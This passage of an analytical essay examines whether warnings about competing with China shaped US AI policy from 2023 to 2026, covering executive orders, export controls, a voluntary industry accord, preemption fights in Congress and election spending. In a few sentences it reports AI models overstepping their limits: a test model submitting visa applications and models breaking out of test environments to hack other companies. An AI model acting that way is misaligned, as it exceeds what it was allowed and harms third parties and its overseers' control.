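Lobbyists' testimony doesn't compare the success rates of requests that mention China and requests that don't. If lobbyists mention China in nine out of ten requests and it makes no difference to the outcome, about nine-tenths of their successes will still involve China, and they may remember those better than the failures. Officials may also cite China to justify decisions they made for other reasons, because national security is easier to defend in public than helping a donor.

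"Getting things done" is also a vague measure of success. Sacks told Capelouto that invoking China had become more powerful in fields from robots to port cranes, especially alongside a national security pitch. An official can respond by spending money or restricting Chinese products, which is different from refusing to regulate an American company. Sacks also saw a limit to the tactic, because when people apply it to everything, "nothing becomes a China national security issue".

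The China argument's influence on officials depends on the specific proposal, as two Democratic senators' responses to the data center moratorium show. Mark Warner called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China the edge in AI, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute. He represents Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so he had a local reason to oppose a moratorium whatever he thought about China. John Fetterman called it "China First" but left room for safety rules, saying the country could adopt "appropriate guardrails" without handing China the win.

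## What the executive actions of 2023 to 2026 show

A president can adopt or drop an AI policy in a day, so warnings about China should affect policy fastest at the White House. From 2023 to 2026, the White House relied mostly on voluntary measures. But in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, his administration imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.

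### From Biden's reporting duty to the order against state laws

| Action | What it required of AI companies | Who had asked for it | How China came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Reports on safety tests and security for the largest models | Altman had asked for something stricter, a license | Mainly in private, among Biden's advisers |
| Trump's revocation, January 2025 | Nothing, and it ended the reporting duty | Technology donors and the Republican platform | Indirectly, as American "global leadership" |
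| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Almost nothing, apart from terms for federal contractors | OpenAI, Google and others | Openly, as a race to win |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Nothing, and it told agencies to challenge state laws that do bind | OpenAI, Google and other companies | As a matter of national and economic security |

Most of Biden's order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to government. The main exception relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time, had to tell the government how they protected its weights and what their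 safety tests had found. The rule was binding but gave officials no power to block a release.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that treated Biden's policy as an obstacle to American leadership, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's scheme for collecting the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so lobbying in 2025 can't explain it, though donors may have influenced the platform. Competition with China was little reason to drop the reporting rule, because sending test results to the government doesn't delay a model's release.

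The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the first of these documents to center on the race. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later called it "a strategy for winning the AI race" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The plan and the orders issued with it largely granted three of the five groups of requests that OpenAI had made that March: faster permits for data centers and power, more use of AI by federal agencies, and help selling American AI abroad. OpenAI got only part of what it wanted on state laws, because the plan only told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. The plan did not address copyright, though Trump sided with developers in a speech the same day.

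The count of three out of five overstates OpenAI's influence. In his last week as president, Biden signed an order opening federal land to data centers, so officials of both parties already wanted more of them. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (George Mason University, 2025) quotes the export order's stated aim of "continued technological dominance", which echoes an order that Trump signed before OpenAI sent its requests. Dean Ball, who wrote the plan, took a job at OpenAI in July 2026, according to The Next Web. That was a year after the plan, so it is weak evidence about why he wrote what he did.

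According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Companies had asked for protection from these laws, but an executive order can't repeal them, and California's SB 53 took effect the next month. The White House also applied the policy unevenly. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek regulation in the states, although the December order threatened states that passed AI rules the administration opposed.

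### The order Trump declined to sign in May 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 90 days early. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft left open what officials should do if a model proved dangerous.

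The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21. Officials called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that parts of the order, which he did not specify, could get in the way of the American lead over China.

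Trump's explanation closely resembled what David Sacks had reportedly just told him. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that any federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and that a voluntary review might later become mandatory. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Earlier that week, Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

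Sacks needed the claim about the future because the China argument is against binding rules. A company could refuse 90 days of voluntary review if it thought the review would help Chinese rivals. The argument applies to a voluntary program only if companies will feel unable to refuse, or if a later president will compel them to take part.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said the three persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

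Musk called the reports about him false. In a post quoted by PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026), he wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Both accounts could be accurate about the timing if Trump decided early on Thursday and called Musk later that morning, in which case Musk did not cause the decision. Meta did not immediately comment.

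Not all of the industry opposed the order. OpenAI supported it, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Axios reported that technology companies broadly supported testing, and the leading developers were already voluntarily giving models to the Commerce Department's testing center. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

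One of Axios' sources gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The source added that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a phrase Lennett attributes to Sacks. A dislike of regulation would explain why Trump was easy to persuade, but not why he planned a ceremony and then cancelled it on the day, unless he learned what the order contained only at the last minute.

According to Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, another possible reason was that some chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send subordinates. That might have led Trump to move the date, but it would not have required changing the text. Some people in the industry had narrower complaints. They asked why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws, and whether a company could share a model with allied governments while American officials were testing it.

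### What changed between the two texts

Trump signed an order with the same title on June 2, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as narrower than the draft. A line-by-line comparison between the draft Gizmodo published and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* shows only one substantive change.

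| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Statement that the section authorizes no mandatory licensing | Included | Included, in identical words |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), using classified tests | The same |
| Who leads the work on software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |
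| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

The other edits are minor, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The bar on licensing was already in the draft that the people who called Trump objected to, so it was not a concession to them. The Treasury also kept its role.

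Even the cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because both texts describe access for "up to" a number of days and neither sets a minimum. Under the May draft, a developer could already have offered 30 days, or none. The change did lower the maximum the government could ask for under the framework, which still matters to a company that finds it awkward to refuse a security agency.

In both versions the period ends when a developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public would get the model later, so a developer that followed the whole process could take longer than 30 days to reach most of its customers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise customers to prepare for delays.

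Officials also had a reason unrelated to China for shortening the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, but only two if each took 30. It was unclear whether the testing center had enough staff to review six at once.

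The revised text did little to ease Sacks's fear that a later president would make the review compulsory, because both versions would give the agencies a testing process. The consultancy EY thought that mandatory approval before release would probably need an act of Congress, except as a condition of government contracts. If so, the main protection against compulsory review is the limits on presidential power, however long the voluntary review lasts.

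Law firms nevertheless saw the June order as a move toward oversight. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to impede AI development. Levi and colleagues thought companies that stayed out might be less likely to become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray noted that because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies.

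### What the four views predicted

Each of the four accounts of industry influence implies something about what should have happened in May and June.

| View | Prediction | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use the China argument to keep rules voluntary | Opponents raise China shortly before officials act | Met | Sacks reportedly did so within a day of the ceremony |
| | The warning turns a binding rule into a voluntary one | Failed | The draft was already voluntary |
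| The warning about China is sound advice | Opponents accept a review that doesn't delay releases | Met | MLex reported that Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" for this reason |
| | A 90-day review would cost the United States part of its lead | Untested | No developer went through one |
| Some companies want rules, for profit or for national security | Leading developers support the order and companies behind them resist it | Met, if the reports are right | OpenAI reportedly supported it, and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it |
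| | Fear of foreign adversaries produces a binding security rule | Failed | The signed order was voluntary |
| Officials and events decide | An alarming event leads to action despite a president's dislike of regulation | Met | Trump signed eight weeks after the Mythos announcement |
| | Trump would have balked even if nobody had called | Untested | Nobody can observe what he would have done |

Most of the predictions that came true don't help choose between the views. Everyone expected someone to mention China, and an order that followed Mythos is compatible with every view. The evidence counts against the critics' main claim, because the warning can't have made this order voluntary. The warning may have delayed the signing by 12 days and shortened an optional review by 60 days.

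The critics and those who think officials decide disagree mainly about what Trump would have done without the calls. He probably would have signed on May 21, since the White House had sent the invitations and at least one official was surprised by Sacks's intervention. The change in the review period is also easiest to explain as a response to the calls. It is less clear whether the warning about China persuaded Trump. Sacks also told him that the companies were already cooperating and that voluntary review could become mandatory, and either argument might have been enough for a president who disliked regulation. Trump could have cited China because it sounded best in public.

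The larger decision, to make oversight voluntary, came earlier. Lennett reports that before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they planned to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The leaked draft ruled out oversight of that kind. If companies used the China argument to turn a binding rule into a voluntary one, they did so between those public comparisons and the leak, before the calls that made the news. Nobody has published a comparable account of who spoke to officials during that period. The drafters may also have written the disclaimer because they expected objections, before hearing any.

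Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the cancellation that the Trump administration would now accept nothing stronger than voluntary measures, but within three weeks it went well beyond them.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one.

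Anthropic argued that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks. Just Security reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts two days earlier. The restriction placed on the company was binding, but it came with no published test, no outside examiner and no stated conditions for lifting it.

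The June 2 order did not prevent this. Its disclaimer means only that one section creates no licensing power, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use its power over exports, and it kept two commercial models from American customers without a new act of Congress. EY had expected mandatory approval to require one.

The episode is the best evidence against the claim that the China argument keeps policy voluntary. People who make that argument warn against restricting leading American developers, and officials restricted one anyway. The day after the restrictions, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the controls, but Z.ai must have built the model earlier, so the controls can have affected only the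 timing and the advertising.

The critics' defenders could answer that officials still presented the restriction as a way to keep technology from foreigners. As with chips, fear of China may make export controls easier to impose than domestic safety rules. That would explain why the administration chose this legal power, but in practice the restriction removed a product from the American market. Dean Ball called the decision "baffling" because the same administration had loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

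Anthropic's relations with the government also make it an unusual case. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026)). A critic could argue that the June restrictions punished a disfavored company and are little evidence of how the government treats the rest of the industry.

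The government's limits on OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 model later in June weaken that argument. The Next Web reports that no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI had good relations with the White House and had supported the May draft, but officials restricted its product too.

No rule required OpenAI to comply, but the government had just shut down a competitor's products, and refusing would have been risky. This made the voluntary arrangement close to compulsory in practice, which is what Sacks had feared from the 90-day review. But it came about through private pressure rather than the framework he objected to.

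### Why executives asked for formal rules

The industry had donated heavily to Trump, but by late June executives at frontier developers were telling Politico that his improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

Their main complaint was that they couldn't plan. Suppose one company always waits 30 days for approval, while another has an even chance of waiting 60 days or not at all. Both wait 30 days on average, but only the first can promise its customers a launch date. In June developers didn't know which models the government would restrict, what evidence would satisfy it or how long a restriction would last. On June 26 the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

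Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group for leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". He didn't want any release to depend on a one-off license, PYMNTS reports. The Next Web reports that he wanted the White House or Congress to write the process down, and warned that companies would face more unpredictable treatment unless they agreed on a standard approach.

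Saif Khan, who had advised Biden's Commerce Department, argued that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts needed to judge a model, and so ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based" system. He called the result an almost complete moratorium on new releases. Khan had worked on the policies that Trump discarded, so he had a reason to portray Trump's approach unfavorably. Ball, who had worked for Trump, also thought officials were probably overreacting, although he called their concerns entirely legitimate.

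The executives' request did not mean that they now favored strict regulation. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the industry expected the government to finish the voluntary framework from the June 2 order and use it instead of the crackdown. Most companies seem to have wanted a predictable process, which could be voluntary. Formal rules can restrain a company, but they can also protect it from officials, for instance by setting a deadline or a standard that it can hold the government to.

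Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that without an orderly process, the government would overreach the next time it was alarmed. They were right about the overreach, but cancelling the May ceremony did not cause it. The draft gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. If Trump had signed it on May 21, their deadline would have been July 20, more than five weeks after the restrictions on Anthropic.

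The June 2 order set an August 1 deadline for the framework. On September 9, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it, in a letter posted by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Developers that had dealt with the government could learn what it expected of them, but outsiders could not tell whether the terms were strict or whether companies had weakened them.

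### The stalled draft for a self-regulatory body

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials also circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization of companies that build the most advanced models.

The best-known American example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them. It has power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. If an executive order created an organization of AI developers, they would not be legally required to join unless Congress passed a law requiring it. Developers could leave when a rule became expensive, and the largest ones might write rules that suited them.

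Even so, a body with published rules and the power to expel members would have been stricter than a set of promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may still allow industry leaders to set up such an organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump and six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document that made self-regulation the government's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) points out that it raised questions about enforcement. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Microsoft's leader had been invited to the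 May ceremony.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The result was much closer to what Sacks wanted. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had asked governments to require outside evaluators inside frontier companies, but under the accord the companies only promised to accept outside scrutiny. The accord left room for later laws, so Amodei could sign it and still seek a requirement.

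Basu's account gives little sign that the China argument determined the form of the accord. Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could govern itself, and praised "tremendous self-policing". That argument for voluntary rules doesn't depend on fear of China. Trump also said that day that he would not "stifle" AI, which fits his long-standing dislike of regulation at least as well as it fits a concern about Chinese competition.

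The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, soon took a tougher tone. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a "failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

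They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. When the task force adopted its charter on October 15, it discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government about security breaches, hacks and failed safeguards. The system would restore part of the reporting that the government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order, but developers would have no legal duty to report.

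The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

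The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

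## What happened when Congress took up the China argument

Congress tested the China argument most directly in 2025, when Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to President Trump's budget bill that May, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state AI rules. OpenAI had already asked the White House for protection from state rules. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it in The New York Times.

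Supporters presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the Senate effort, argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers in a race they had to win. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, defended a single national approach by citing Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will shape the world.

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. The vote is very weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because representatives were also voting on taxes, health spending and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

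In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but each provision has to affect federal money. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to broadband funding, so states that wanted a share of a new $500 million would have to suspend their AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected.

Senator Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying it could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz also voted to remove it, and said China was among the outside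 interests that had opposed the compromise.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so the other 47 senators needed only four Republicans to remove the moratorium. Once Blackburn had left the deal and defeat looked certain, the other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular provision. The vote doesn't show how many of them would have kept it if their votes could have changed the outcome.

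It also doesn't show that senators rejected the warning about China. A senator could believe the whole warning and still think states should make their own laws, or that Congress should not cancel protections for children and musicians without replacing them. The warning did not outweigh those objections, even for a Republican majority.

Critics of the industry can reply that this was an unusually hard case for the China argument. Cruz wanted senators to take away powers that states already had, and most of the laws at stake had little to do with frontier models. It is easier to persuade legislators not to act. The defeat is therefore good evidence that the argument can't get Congress to pass whatever companies want, but weaker evidence that it can't help them block a new safety rule.

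### Preemption after 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November 2025 Trump wrote that China would "easily catch us in the AI race" unless Congress replaced state rules with one federal standard. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, then gave up. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the bill Congress passed did cover how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Trump turned to his December order against state laws, but the order could not repeal them.

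Meanwhile, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. It describes the White House's March 2026 framework as focused on preempting state rules. If Congress does nothing, companies that oppose regulation avoid a federal safety law but still face state laws that only Congress can reliably override.

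| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium | Most AI laws, for ten years | No federal safety rules |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Federal measures against catastrophic risk |
| July 2026 | Original FRONTIER Act | A patchwork of state rules on frontier models | Audits, risk assessments and incident reports |
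| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | A duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models |

In 2025, supporters of preemption offered no safety rules in return, but by September 2026 Senate negotiators were offering a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model probably explains part of the change. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the debate to April 2026, after months in which the administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to preempt state safety laws.

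The dispute continued over a narrower proposal. The three-year preemption clause in the Great American AI Act covered only state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

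Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains that a compromise is difficult because Democrats want exceptions for more kinds of state law, and each exception is likely to lose Republican votes. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed.

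### Why the lack of a federal law proves little

Opponents of a safety bill need to stop it at only one of its many stages. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Senate was no faster, although AI safety had become a bipartisan cause. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of these proposals had a date for a vote. When supporters of two safety bills tried to fast-track them that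 month, Republican senators blocked both attempts. Fast-tracking normally requires unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it.

Lobbying may have contributed to these failures, but there are other explanations. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) emphasizes that legislators had not agreed on an approach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Congressional leaders also have little reason to spend scarce floor time on a bill the president might veto. Congress passes few AI laws of any kind. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law at the end of that year, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets nonconsensual publication of intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

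Preemption failed in the same Congress even though some of the richest companies in the country wanted it, so the failure of safety bills does not prove that lobbying stopped them. The evidence would be stronger if safety bills that companies fought failed much more often than equally popular technology bills that no company opposed.

### Election money

Companies and investors can also try to change who sits in Congress. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups by late September 2026. That total includes donations from opposing sides, and the groups had not spent all of it on congressional races.

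| Group | What it wants | Money | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook | About $100 million at launch | August 2025 |
| | | Just over $20 million left | November 2026 |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic | November 2026 |
| Meta's groups | State politicians friendly to AI | $65 million planned | February 2026 |

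*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for Leading the Future, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the Anthropic total. The New York Times reported Meta's plans for state elections. Public First Action is a nonprofit allied with a network of super PACs. Anthropic did not allow its gift to be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

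The side that favors safety rules spent more on congressional campaigns. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million supporting or opposing candidates by November 6. Gage attributes $44.4 million of that to groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's power, and $27.9 million to Leading the Future and its allies. These figures exclude policy advertisements that don't support or oppose a candidate.

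#### The primaries

Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

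Bores lost the June primary. Leading the Future's spending is a doubtful explanation for his loss, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Legislators might still take the result as a warning against writing safety laws.

#### November 2026

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where estimates of the group's spending on the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

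Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, which makes it hard to tell whether voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. The Public First network backed candidates of both parties who it thought would support safety rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, although the same donors funded both. Two groups that campaign against the industry's influence targeted 11 candidates. All 11 lost, but most of them were also Republicans.

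A high win rate can be just as misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods AI donors copied, backed 18 candidates in close races and that ten of them won, a success rate of 56%. Fairshake also gave small sums to 74 candidates who were going to win anyway, which raised its overall rate to 91% without changing the outcome of any more elections. A Fairshake spokesman advertised a success rate of roughly 92%.

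Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on candidates who are sure to win can still buy influence, because they may be grateful or want the money again. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes such spending as a way to buy or reward loyalty. A super PAC can also influence legislators who fear that it will spend against them, though Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected that fear to fade after November.

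We can't learn much from these results about how voters judged the China argument. Leading the Future had promised to oppose policies that helped China, but AI super PACs often advertised on other subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

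### The bills of December 2026

A month after the election, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

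| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a company needs before release | Evaluation, but no federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
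| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, but it would still be binding, because the government could stop a release. The MONITOR Act would create the kind of licensing that Sam Altman requested in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

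The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before release and also before the company used it internally, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The regulator could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

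#### How companies have responded

Companies had said more about regulation in general than about these particular texts. In September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to require them at every company.

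The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Anthropic has asked for. Like the outline that Amodei published in November, it combines embedded evaluators with limits on the pace of development. Under the preference attainment method, Anthropic would score well if the draft became law. But the sponsors say they were also consulting outside experts, and legislators had their own reasons to want evaluators inside the companies because of the summer's accidents.

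OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called in the same week for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI, but that general call doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting any of the three bills. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, which, according to Gage, believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

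#### How sponsors and opponents bring in China

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act barely addressed the race with China when they released their outline. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention China. Jacobs talked about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, while Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said the bill would give companies clear rules and leave room for states. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, appealed to the election instead, arguing that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

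Republicans who support rules have been more likely to appeal to American leadership. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, praised an early version in similar terms in an endorsement posted by Capitol Releases. These supporters did not think that audits and incident reports would make the country lose its lead. But their bill was also meant to give companies relief from differing state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's version by December 4.

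Fear of China also continued to hurt at least one company. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Legislators who worry about China can evidently be hostile to an American technology company when they think it is helping China.

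#### The votes a law would need

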